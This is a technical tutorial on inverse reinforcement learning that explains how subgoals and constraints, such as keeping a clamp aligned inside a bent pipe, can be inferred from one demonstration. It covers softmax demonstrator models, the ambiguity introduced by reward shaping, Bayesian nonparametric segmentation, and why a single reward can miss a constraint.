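# Inferring Subgoals and Constraints from a Single Demonstration with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

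## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL does the reverse and infers a reward function from behaviour. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), Kalman posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964. Ng and Russell brought it into machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They meant it for teaching machines skills by example and for finding out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

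Suppose a robot arm holding a clamp sees one demonstration, in which the clamp crosses open space to the mouth of a straight pipe, lines its axis up with the pipe's, and slides along to the far end. The robot must then do the same on a bent pipe. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) used this task to test their method, CBN-IRL, on pipes that turn through 90 degrees, through 180 degrees, or several times.

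The robot should learn to move the clamp to the pipe's mouth and then to its far end, keeping the clamp co-axial with the pipe and close to its centreline between the two. The alignment constraint doesn't apply during the approach, when the clamp may point anywhere. Replaying the recorded straight-line motion wouldn't work here, because the clamp would leave the pipe at the first bend. Learning only to reach the far end isn't enough either, because the clamp could travel there through open air or at an angle that makes it hit the pipe.

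AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, faces the same difficulty. Every turn a driver makes on the way to the airport is evidence of the destination, but an observer can infer the driver's refusal to mount the pavement only from the fact that it never happens. A system that learns people's goals but not their constraints can reach the right goal by doing something they would refuse to do.

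### States, actions and rewards

Most IRL takes place inside a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a formal description of a task that unfolds in steps. A state describes the situation at one moment; for the clamp, its position and orientation. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as a small move or turn. The dynamics give the next state from the present state and action, or a probability for each possible next state where chance plays a part. The reward is a number for each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

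r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by someone who does the task acceptably, but not necessarily perfectly.

A reward defined on raw coordinates transfers poorly from one pipe to another, so methods describe states by features, which are measured properties such as distance from a wall. Park and colleagues used five for the clamp: its progress from the pipe opening, its distance from the pipe, its distance from the centreline, the angle between clamp and pipe, and a yes-or-no value for collision. Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which reduces the problem to finding a few weights. The reward then cannot depend on anything outside the list, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement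 Learning* (2026) points out that features inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about.

Behaviour cloning skips the reward and copies the actions by fitting a direct map from states to actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that small errors carry the learner away from the demonstrated path, where it makes further errors, and that the copied policy transfers poorly to an environment with different dynamics. A reward is also a much shorter description than a policy. "Reach the far end" fits in a line, whereas the policy that achieves it needs an entry for every position the clamp might be in.

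### A demonstrator who is nearly optimal

Inferring rewards from actions requires a model of how rewards produce actions. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action, but people make mistakes, and under this model a single mistake would rule out the true reward. Most current methods instead assume that the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, and that a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses.

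The cost of a mistake comes from the action value Q(s, a): the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The softmax model, also called Boltzmann rationality, then gives each action the probability

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The parameter α measures confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the best action takes nearly all the probability.

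Suppose the clamp is two moves from the mouth of the pipe, the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The clamp can move forward or sideways. If it moves forward, it can arrive on the second move, so Q is 0.9. If it moves sideways, it needs another move to return, so it arrives on the fourth move and Q is 0.9³ = 0.729. The difference is 0.171. Under the model, the probability of moving forward is 54 per cent with α = 1, 85 per cent with α = 10, and about 99.98 per cent with α = 50.

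We can also use these probabilities to infer the goal from an observed step. If a rival hypothesis puts the goal two moves away to the side, the two Q values swap. With α = 10, seeing the clamp go forward then favours the mouth of the pipe over the rival by 85 to 15, or about 5.5 to 1. For a whole demonstration, we multiply the step probabilities together. (The dynamics contribute factors too, but these don't depend on the reward, so they cancel in the comparison.) The odds depend strongly on α. With α = 50, the same forward step favours the mouth of the pipe by about 5,000 to 1. If that step was a slip, it favours the wrong goal by the same odds, and a single demonstration may contain little else to correct the error.

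A close relative of this model scores whole trajectories, that is, whole sequences of states and actions. If the dynamics are deterministic, the maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) the probability

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z

if the trajectory is feasible, and zero if it isn't. Here β plays the part of α, and Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Take β = 1, a reward of −1 per move, and three feasible routes of four, five and six moves. Their probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Each extra move divides a route's probability by e, roughly 2.7.

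*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's has the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the unknown weights are. Many policies match, and the principle is to choose the most random of them because it assumes the least beyond the data. Solving this optimisation problem produces the exponential form, with the feature weights as the Lagrange multipliers for the matching conditions. The weights are fitted by repeatedly computing the model's behaviour under the current weights, comparing its feature totals with the demonstrator's, and adjusting the weights to close the gap. If the demonstrator's clamp spends less time at a bad angle than the model's does, the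 weight on angle goes down.

The two models differ only in how they value future steps. In the softmax model above, values are calculated as if the demonstrator will act optimally after the current step. In the maximum-entropy model, they also account for the demonstrator's future randomness, so a state with two equally good ways forward is worth slightly more than a state with one.

The trajectory formula can give wrong predictions when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which an agent can take a certain two-step route to a state worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the same state half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. A sensible agent would not take the shortcut. But multiplying the trajectory formula by the transition probabilities treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a fixed penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. With strong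 enough discounting, the model then predicts that the agent takes the shortcut. Maximum causal entropy fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, not the randomness in the transitions.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any recording. The softmax model rules out this explanation when behaviour is clearly directed, because an agent with nothing to gain would choose at random, and a clamp that heads straight for a pipe is unlikely to be choosing at random.

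Potential shaping is harder to get rid of. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for each step from s to s′ into

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses the same amount as it descends, ignoring discounting. Suppose the start has height 2, the mouth of the pipe 5, a spot off to the side 1, and the end 0. A route through the mouth collects +3 and then −5, for a total of −2. A route through the side spot collects −1 twice, which is also −2. Shaping changes the total reward of every complete route from the same start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this kind always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved a converse: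 apart from rescaling the reward, any other transformation can make the optimal policy worse, unless one assumes more about the task. Reward designers had already found that an agent may go round in circles to collect a bonus for approaching a goal if it gets no matching penalty for retreating.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help this time. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.729 both fall by the height of the clamp's current state, so the gap is still 0.171 and the predicted behaviour is the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives this as the reason the likelihood is flat in certain directions, so that no fitting procedure can choose between the rewards along them.

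In the clamp example, the robot earns a shaped reward of 3 for reaching the mouth of the pipe, which makes the mouth look like a subgoal. In the original reward it may earn nothing there. The two rewards predict the same behaviour, so an inferred reward of 3 at the mouth doesn't show that the demonstrator valued being there.

Even infinitely many demonstrations would leave the reward partly ambiguous, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the demonstrator follows the softmax model with a known α, the demonstrations determine the reward except for three kinds of change: potential shaping, changes to transitions the agent can never reach, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less because they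 never make mistakes, and how often someone takes a worse option shows how much worse it is. The demonstrations also put almost no constraint on the reward in states that such a demonstrator never visits.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same limit more generally, for a broad class of state and action spaces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also reaches it in a more general setting, and concludes that any sharper result needs added structure, such as a restriction on the form of the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that the ambiguity can also be resolved by observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

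Reward differences that come only from shaping matter little if all one wants is good behaviour, because the optimal policy is the same. Differences in states the demonstration never reached matter more, because they change what a robot will do once it gets there. For example, a single pass along a straight pipe doesn't include the bends that the robot will meet next.

### Rules as well as rewards

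So far, the reward has represented everything the demonstrator cares about. But "keep the clamp aligned" seems more like a rule, and we can express a rule in several ways.

A hard constraint forbids certain states or actions regardless of their reward. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a weak engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². The first limit is legal and the second is physical, but the model represents both as sets of state-action pairs that never occur.

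A penalty is a negative reward for a state or action, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. For example, a driver who is late for a flight will pay a parking charge rather than miss the plane.

A cost constraint is an upper limit on the expected total of some cost over a whole run. For example, a delivery firm might allow its vans an average of £5 in tolls per trip. If nineteen trips are free and one costs £80, the average is £4, which is within the limit even though one trip cost sixteen times that limit. In symbols, with costs c₀, c₁, c₂, …, a discount factor γ and a limit ε, the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … must be at most ε. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, no run with nonzero probability may incur a cost, so the cost constraint becomes a hard constraint.

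A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost constraints. The agent maximises reward among the policies that satisfy every constraint, as the firm's drivers might look for the quickest routes within the toll budget.

Real rules often depend on context. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where a short gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather but dangerous at speed in the rain. The clamp's alignment rule also depends on context, since it applies only during one part of the task.

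When the constraints are also unknown, the ambiguity gets worse, because different pairings of reward and constraint can explain the same recording. A demonstrator who avoids a place may dislike it or may be forbidden to enter it. Liu and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint. The clamp robot, however, is given neither the subgoals nor the alignment rule and has to infer both from a single recording.

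## Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

Subgoals leave more direct evidence in a recording than constraints do, because the demonstrator moves towards them. The clamp moves first towards the mouth of the pipe and then towards the far end. A single reward covering both parts has to be fairly complicated. It's simpler to divide the recording and give each part its own reward, but then someone has to decide where to divide it and how many parts there are. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) proposed BN-IRL, a method that infers both from the data. CBN-IRL later added constraints to it.

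### What counts as a subgoal

A subgoal is a state, or a set of feature values, that explains part of a demonstration, meaning that the actions in that part are good choices for reaching the subgoal. Those actions form a segment. In BN-IRL, a segment need not be continuous in time.

A waypoint is a point for a controller to pass through and, unlike a subgoal, it needn't have mattered to anyone. Points taken every centimetre along the clamp's path would make good waypoints, but the demonstrator wasn't trying to reach any of them. A change-point is a moment when the motion itself changes, for example in speed or direction. The clamp changes direction if it swings round a shelf, even though it is still heading for the pipe.

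A skill is behaviour that a robot can run again. It is usually formalised as an option, which has a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a rule for stopping. A subgoal specifies only the aim. Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), extends the 2012 work by turning subgoals into options. The robot may start near any state recorded in the segment, follows the best policy for reaching the subgoal, and stops when it gets close.

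Michini also allows a subgoal to be a combination of feature values, and any state with those values reaches it. For the clamp, the subgoal "zero progress from the opening, zero distance from the centreline" is reached at the mouth of any pipe.

### How BN-IRL explains a recording

For a subgoal g, the reward is

R(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

The 1 could be any positive number. Restricting the reward to this form removes much of the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, because a shaped version of this reward usually has nonzero values in many states and so isn't a candidate. But the restriction is an assumption, and nothing in the recording shows that the demonstrator's reward had this form.

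BN-IRL then assumes that the demonstrator picks a segment before each action and acts towards that segment's subgoal. Observation i is a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, with a hidden label zᵢ that gives the number of its segment. If zᵢ = j, the probability of aᵢ comes from the same softmax model as before, with the action values calculated as if the only reward were at segment j's subgoal, gⱼ.

The labels need a prior that doesn't fix the number of segments, so BN-IRL uses the Chinese restaurant process. It is named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where the customers are observations and the tables are segments. An observation is more likely to join a segment that already has many observations. If n observations already have labels, and nⱼ of them are in segment j, the next observation joins segment j with probability nⱼ/(n + η) and starts a new segment with probability η/(n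 + η), where η is a concentration parameter. Each new segment draws its subgoal at random from a list of candidates, which Michini limits to the states that the demonstrator visited.

To find the most probable labels and subgoals given the recording, BN-IRL uses Gibbs sampling, which changes one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Checking every possibility would be impractical because ten observations can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion.

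The algorithm computes the action values for every candidate subgoal and starts with all the observations in one segment. It then redraws each segment's subgoal, favouring candidates that make the segment's actions probable. Next it redraws the observations' segment labels one at a time, with probability proportional to the prior times the action's likelihood. The Chinese restaurant process gives a grouping the same probability whatever order the observations arrive in, so the algorithm can treat each observation as the latest arrival. After many rounds it discards the early samples, which depend on the starting point, and reports the most frequent combination of subgoals and labels.

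Michini proves that, if the model is right, this combination converges to the most probable one as the number of rounds grows. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds that takes.

### Updating one label

Suppose nine of the clamp's moves have labels, six in the segment heading for the mouth of the pipe and three in the segment heading for the far end. With η = 1, the tenth move has a prior probability of 6/10 of belonging to the mouth segment, 3/10 of belonging to the far-end segment and 1/10 of starting a new one.

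The tenth move takes the clamp further into the pipe. Someone heading for the mouth would make this move with probability 0.1, and someone heading for the far end with probability 0.8. Suppose the subgoal drawn for the possible new segment gives the move probability 0.25.

| Segment | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth of the pipe | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Far end | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
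| New segment | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.325, gives the posteriors. The action has outweighed the prior, which favoured the mouth by two to one. The algorithm then draws a label with these probabilities rather than always choosing the far end, so it assigns the move to the mouth on about one round in five. These unlikely draws let it escape from a bad early grouping.

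### How many segments?

A larger η makes new segments more likely. With ten observations, the expected number of segments under the prior is about 1.3 when η is 0.1, 2.9 when η is 1, and 7.2 when η is 10. In the example above, raising η from 1 to 10 would increase the probability of a new segment from 8 to 45 per cent. The expected number also grows slowly with the length of the recording, roughly as η log N for N observations. With η = 1, a hundred observations give about five segments.

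In practice the data often outweigh η, because a segment's likelihood is a product over all its observations. Michini reports that η had little effect on the results in experiments with a radio-controlled car.

The confidence parameter α had a much larger effect. Michini recorded the car making right turns of three different radii, then ran a continuous-state extension of BN-IRL 50 times for each α value tested. The algorithm found one subgoal when α was below about 10 and about three when α was between 10 and 60. Above 60 it found more, because it treated small wobbles as deliberate.

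Three subgoals is the right answer here only because the driver meant to make three different turns. Michini points out that the same recording could have come from a driver who was trying to repeat a single turn and doing it badly, in which case one subgoal would be right. We can't tell from the recording which was the case, so the number of subgoals depends on how skilled we assume the demonstrator to be. Michini suggests calibrating α first by asking the demonstrator to repeat one manoeuvre and raising α until the algorithm starts finding a second subgoal. This works only if the demonstrator is available for another session.

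### What the experiments found

Michini's thesis describes three tests on a 20-by-20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in a neighbouring one otherwise. The score was the number of recorded steps at which the learned policy's action differed from the demonstrator's.

In the first test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. BN-IRL reached its lowest error after about 40 rounds and had located all three subgoals by round 100, although the labels of some ambiguous moves were still changing.

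The second test was less favourable to BN-IRL because the method's assumption was false. A single reward, a weighted sum of six distances, generated all five demonstrations. Michini compared BN-IRL with three methods that look for one reward. All four still reached the same error. BN-IRL and two of the others did so within 20 rounds, while Bayesian IRL took about 100.

In the third test, the demonstrator went round a loop of four subgoals and finished at the starting square. BN-IRL found all four subgoals, but the three single-reward methods did not converge to a good policy. If reward depends only on position and makes the starting square worth returning to, the agent has no reason to leave it. The single-reward methods would need a state that also recorded progress round the loop.

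BN-IRL solves one planning problem for each distinct state in the recording, all at the start, while the other methods solve a new one every round. On the second test it took 17 seconds in total, and the others took 17, 24 and 344. Michini chose an example on which BN-IRL and the fastest of the other methods would take about the same time. BN-IRL has a speed advantage when the recording is short and the environment is large, and a disadvantage when there is a lot of data and only one goal.

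In one physical demonstration, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, around a path by hand while cameras tracked it. A grid fine enough to represent even a two-dimensional version of this problem would need more than 10 billion states, so Michini replaced the action values with a simpler measure of how close the recorded velocity was to the one a basic controller would choose to head straight for the subgoal. The algorithm found four subgoals, one at each corner of the path, in about three seconds. A real quadrotor then flew through them.

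A subgoal can be a way of moving as well as a place. In another experiment, the car drove for 30 seconds, and its state consisted of its velocity, turning rate and wheel speed. The extended method found six subgoals, corresponding to stopping, driving straight, turning left or right, and drifting left or right.

BN-IRL also inferred a false subgoal from real data. Given 1,000 observations of pedestrians crossing a university atrium, it found the four main destinations and one extra subgoal, which Michini attributes to noise in the velocities.

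I would put less weight on the grid scores than on the subgoals themselves.

The scores count errors only on recorded steps, so they don't measure what the learned policy would do in a state the demonstrator never visited.

### Putting the order back

BN-IRL does badly in new states because of its prior, the Chinese restaurant process. This prior uses only the sizes of the segments, so shuffling the observations would not change the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) shows that when BN-IRL predicts an action in a new state, the probability of each subgoal depends only on how many observations are already assigned to it. In the worked example, the robot would aim for the mouth of the pipe with probability 0.6 even if its clamp were already halfway along the inside.

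Michini's workaround is to visit the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them. That gives the robot a sensible plan, but the ordering is applied after the demonstration has been segmented, so it doesn't improve the segments. A single clumsy move in the middle of the approach can still get its own label, because the prior does not favor giving adjacent moves the same label.

Šošić and colleagues replace the prior with a distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process. Each observation links to another observation or to itself, and observations connected by links form a segment. Links to nearby observations are more probable, and in one version "nearby" means close in time.

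In the earlier example of ten clamp moves, the first six head for the mouth and the next three for the far end. If a link from the tenth move has weight 1/2 to the previous move, 1/4 to the one before, and so on, and a self-link has weight 0.1, the weights add up to 0.875 for the far-end segment and 0.123 for the mouth segment. The tenth move's prior probability of joining the far-end segment rises from 0.3 to about 0.80, and its prior probability of joining the mouth segment falls from 0.6 to 0.11. With the same action likelihoods as before, the posterior for the far end rises from 74 to 95 per cent.

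A second version links states rather than observations, and measures distance by the expected number of steps from one state to the other. Each state then has one subgoal, which lets the model predict actions in states that the demonstrator never visited. This version suits a demonstrator whose choices depend only on the current state. If the path crosses itself and the demonstrator acts differently the second time, the time-based version works better. Both versions can keep a small constant weight for distant links, to allow for a demonstrator who returns to an earlier subgoal.

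The researchers tested the time-based version on eight tasks that a person demonstrated by guiding a robot arm, and compared the inferred subgoals with their own manual segmentation. On average, the typical distance between the two was more than 70 per cent smaller than with BN-IRL. The new method also used a different likelihood, described below, so the improvement can't be attributed to time order alone.

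They tested the state-based version on randomly generated problems with 100 states and ten actions, where the demonstrator chose the best action 90 per cent of the time. When few states had rewards, both BN-IRL and the new method beat the single-reward methods. When many did, BN-IRL did much worse, and assigning new states to the nearest segment afterwards didn't fix this. The new method still did best, even though the subgoal assumption no longer held. Distance evidently helps most when the algorithm uses it while forming the segments.

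### Subgoals the demonstrator never reached

Limiting the candidates to visited states keeps the computation small, but it assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal. This assumption can fail if the recording stops before the demonstrator reaches a subgoal. It can also fail if two paths head toward a place that neither reaches, in which case BN-IRL needs two subgoals instead of one.

When every state is a candidate subgoal, the softmax likelihood favours subgoals close to the recorded path, because discounting shrinks the differences between action values when the goal is far away. In the earlier two-action example, with the goal two moves away, α = 10 and γ = 0.9, the clamp moved forward with probability 85 per cent. If the goal is 20 moves away, the difference between the two action values falls from 0.171 to about 0.026 and the probability falls to 56 per cent, so the step looks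 almost random even though the demonstrator is just as purposeful. Šošić and colleagues found that the likelihood also favours corners and edges of a grid, where an agent tends to linger because the walls block some of its moves.

Their remedy is to rescale the action values in each state:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q),

where the minimum and maximum are over the actions available in s. The best action always scores 1 and the worst 0, however distant the subgoal and however large its reward. There is a price, since the rescaled values no longer show how much a mistake costs. A state where the choice hardly matters looks the same as one where it matters a great deal.

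This change makes it possible to measure how uncertain a subgoal is. When Šošić and colleagues reran Michini and How's three-subgoal grid experiment, one segment of the demonstration went round the right-hand end of a wall. Many squares on the far side were plausible subgoals, because someone heading for any of them would have taken the same route.

### Curved paths and richer rewards

A subgoal does not specify the route to it. Between subgoals, the model predicts that the demonstrator will take the best path the dynamics allow, which in open space is usually a straight line. If the demonstrator follows a curve instead, explaining it requires either treating many of the moves as mistakes or adding subgoals along the curve.

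Suppose the clamp follows a bend with a centreline radius of 10 cm, moving in a straight line from each subgoal to the next. To stay within 5 mm of the centreline, it needs three segments for a 90-degree bend and five for a 180-degree bend. To stay within 1 mm, it needs six and twelve segments, respectively.

Adding subgoals always works eventually. Šošić and colleagues note that if every state can have its own subgoal, the model can reproduce any rule that assigns an action to each state. But by then the subgoals are only a description of the path, much like waypoints, and they won't help on a pipe that bends somewhere else. The demonstrator in the pipe had one destination and one rule about how to get there. (Park and colleagues later used BN-IRL as a baseline on this task.)

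*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) gives each segment its own reward, a weighted sum of features that can favour a kind of route as well as a destination. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the demonstrator switches between a reward that favours land and one that favours water, with the same destination under both. The model also learns the probability of switching from one reward to another in each state. This probability can depend on features of the state, such as whether there is a barrier, so the model can predict switching in places the demonstrator never visited.

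The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each reward was to be active at each moment and adjusting the rewards and switching probabilities to make the recorded behaviour more probable. Once these converge, it finds the most probable sequence of rewards for each trajectory, which divides the trajectory into segments. Unlike BN-IRL, it requires the number of rewards to be set in advance.

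Nguyen and colleagues applied this to 59 taxi journeys in Singapore with the same start and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. One of the model's two rewards favoured driving directly to the destination, and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers following the detour reward tended to keep following it at low speeds and switch to the direct reward at high speeds. A method that allowed only one reward per journey found two versions of the direct reward and missed the detour. The two-reward model also gave the journeys a higher likelihood, but nobody had recorded what the drivers intended, so the idea that they meant to take the detour remains an interpretation.

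Ranchod and colleagues (2015) used fuller rewards without fixing the number of segments in advance. According to Šošić and colleagues, the 2015 model treats the active reward as a hidden state that changes over time, and lets different trajectories share skills from a common pool. The model is very flexible but slow, because each round of Gibbs sampling requires solving several IRL problems.

In principle, a richer reward could handle the bent pipe with two segments by weighting alignment only in the second. But inferring a richer reward takes more data, and the clamp robot has only one trajectory, with one switch in it. Nguyen and colleagues used up to 1,500 trajectories in one grid world and 500 in the other, and their estimates of the switching probabilities were poor where few trajectories were relevant.

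## Why one reward for the whole task can miss a constraint

Instead of using separate constraints, ordinary IRL could infer one reward for the whole task, with low values wherever the demonstrator's rules forbid the robot to go. Such a reward often describes the recorded behaviour well, but it can fail when the layout, the task or the limits change, or when a rule holds for only part of the task.

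### How a penalty can replace a constraint

The delivery firm in the earlier example limits its vans to an average of £5 in tolls per trip. It could drop the limit and instead add a penalty, in minutes, to a driver's recorded delivery time for every pound spent on tolls. With a penalty of zero, drivers take a toll road whenever it saves time, and they overspend. As the penalty rises they spend less, until at some penalty the average is exactly £5.

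At that price, the drivers' policy is also the best policy under the original limit. Write R for its average reward, C for its average cost and ξ for the price. The drivers chose it because it maximises R − ξC, so any other policy, with reward R′ and cost C′, satisfies

R′ − ξC′ ≤ R − ξC, and therefore R′ ≤ R − ξ(C − C′).

If the other policy respects the limit, C′ is at most C, so R′ is at most R, which means that no policy within the limit does better.

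The penalty weight ξ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the feature weights in maximum-entropy IRL. It turns a problem with reward r and a limit on the cost c into an unconstrained one with reward r − ξc. This correspondence between a limit and a penalty weight is called Lagrangian duality.

The argument relied on some price bringing the average to exactly £5, which doesn't always happen. If every trip is alike, all the drivers may switch to free roads at the same price. At that price they don't care which road they take, so some of their best policies stay within the limit and others exceed it.

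Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions that rule this out. Some policy must stay strictly below every limit, and the agent's objective must include a strictly convex regulariser, which is an extra term, such as a bonus for randomness, that ensures there is exactly one best policy. They prove that the constrained problem then has the same solution as the unconstrained problem with reward r − ξc, for a suitable ξ. Maximum causal entropy models already include such a regulariser.

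The strongest case for a single reward is that IRL can reproduce the behaviour exactly without an explicit constraint, if the demonstrator fits the model and the candidate rewards are flexible enough to include the penalty.

The result doesn't cover most hard constraints, though. A hard constraint sets a limit of zero on violations, and no policy can go below zero. Also, a softmax agent gives every action some probability, so a finite penalty makes a forbidden action rare but never eliminates it.

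### The price belongs to one environment

The multiplier measures how much reward the agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser. That depends on what else the environment offers.

Suppose the clamp loses 1 point of reward for every move, and a further 10 for leaving the pipe before the far end. On a gently bent pipe, cutting across through open air might save 5 moves. The penalty exceeds the saving, so the clamp stays in the pipe. If a pipe doubles back on itself, its two ends are close together, and cutting across might save 20 moves. The clamp then leaves the pipe, although the rule against leaving it is the same.

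In the original demonstration the pipe was straight, so the route inside it was the shortest from the mouth to the far end. A penalty of zero explains that part of the demonstration as well as a penalty of 10 does. A single reward can therefore miss the rule completely and still fit the demonstration just as well.

When a limit does affect behaviour, ignoring it can also distort the rest of the reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 2, and may take the better one at most 75 per cent of the time. The agent's objective includes an entropy bonus, so without the limit it would take the better action 88 per cent of the time. The limit lowers this to 75 per cent.

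IRL that ignores the limit infers from the 3 to 1 odds that the actions differ in value by log 3, or about 1.1. The true difference is 2, and the limit accounts for the missing 0.9. If someone lifts the limit, the demonstrator will choose the better action 88 per cent of the time, but the robot will still choose it 75 per cent of the time.

Telling the learner about the limit doesn't recover the true difference of 2 either. The limit would hold the agent at 75 per cent for any difference of 1.1 or more, so all of those values fit the behaviour. The answer is less precise than the unconstrained method's, but it includes the true reward, which the unconstrained method had ruled out.

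### Two tasks under the same limit

The duality result relied on a demonstrator whose choices are partly random. The main negative results in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concern demonstrators who optimise exactly. A single-state problem is enough to illustrate these results.

Each day a van takes either road A, a toll road that costs 1, or road B, which is free. The average cost may not exceed 0.5. Road A earns a reward of 1 and road B earns 0, so the best policy within the limit is to take each road half the time, for an average reward of 0.5.

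Without the limit, this mixture is optimal only if A and B have the same reward. If one had a higher reward, always taking it would beat the mixture. But when the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including "always A", which has an average cost of 1, twice the limit. A robot planning with this reward might therefore exceed the limit, depending on how its planner breaks ties.

Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs, every reward that explains an optimal demonstrator also has optimal policies that violate the constraints. This happens because a CMDP may have only randomised optimal policies, while an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic one.

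This doesn't contradict the duality result. A softmax agent that values A and B equally takes each half the time, so its randomness breaks the tie in the right way. The problem also doesn't arise in the same form for hard constraints, because removing the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy. The result matters for a demonstrator who optimises exactly under a constraint with a nonzero budget.

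A second task creates a problem that is harder to fix. On another route the free road is slower, so A earns 3 instead of 1. The limit hasn't changed, and the best policy is still to take each road half the time. But a penalty on A would have to be exactly 1 to explain that policy in the first task and exactly 3 to explain it in the second.

| Penalty on A | First task (A earns 1) | Second task (A earns 3) |
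|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any mixture is optimal | Always A |
| 2 | Always B | Always A |
| 3 | Always B | Any mixture is optimal |

No shared penalty makes both demonstrators optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that such a penalty may not exist, even if the learner knows both rewards.

Randomness doesn't help this time. With softmax choices and α = 1, a penalty of 1 gives an even split in the first task, but the van then takes the toll road 88 per cent of the time in the second. A penalty of 3 gives an even split in the second task but reduces toll-road use in the first to 12 per cent. With a penalty of 2, the van takes the toll road 27 per cent of the time in the first task and 73 per cent in the second.

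By contrast, "take the toll road on at most half the days" describes both demonstrators. (Lindner and colleagues' own method infers shared limits of this kind without knowing the individual rewards.)

### What a reward needs in order to carry over

These examples do not show how accurately a learner must recover the reward before using it elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour answer this for a learner that is given the costs and limits and infers only the reward, the reverse of the usual set-up in constraint learning.

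They say IRL generalises to a set of new environments if every reward that fits the demonstrator leads to the same behaviour in each environment. Their theorem keeps the earlier conditions and also requires a regulariser, such as entropy, that keeps every action's probability above zero. Under these conditions, IRL generalises to all sufficiently small changes to the dynamics, together with all possible limits, if and only if every reward that fits the demonstrator differs from the true one by at most a constant added everywhere.

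That rules out potential shaping, which was harmless in the original environment. Rewards in this setting depend on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, so the shaping part of the reward has the old dynamics built into it.

The earlier heights were 2 for the start, 5 for the mouth of the pipe and 1 for a spot off to the side. Ignoring discounting, moving forward from the start earns a bonus of 3 because it used to lead to the mouth. On another robot with a worn joint, the same action leads to the side spot. Proper shaping would now give −1, but the stored reward still gives 3. The extra 4 may be enough to make the robot choose a useless move.

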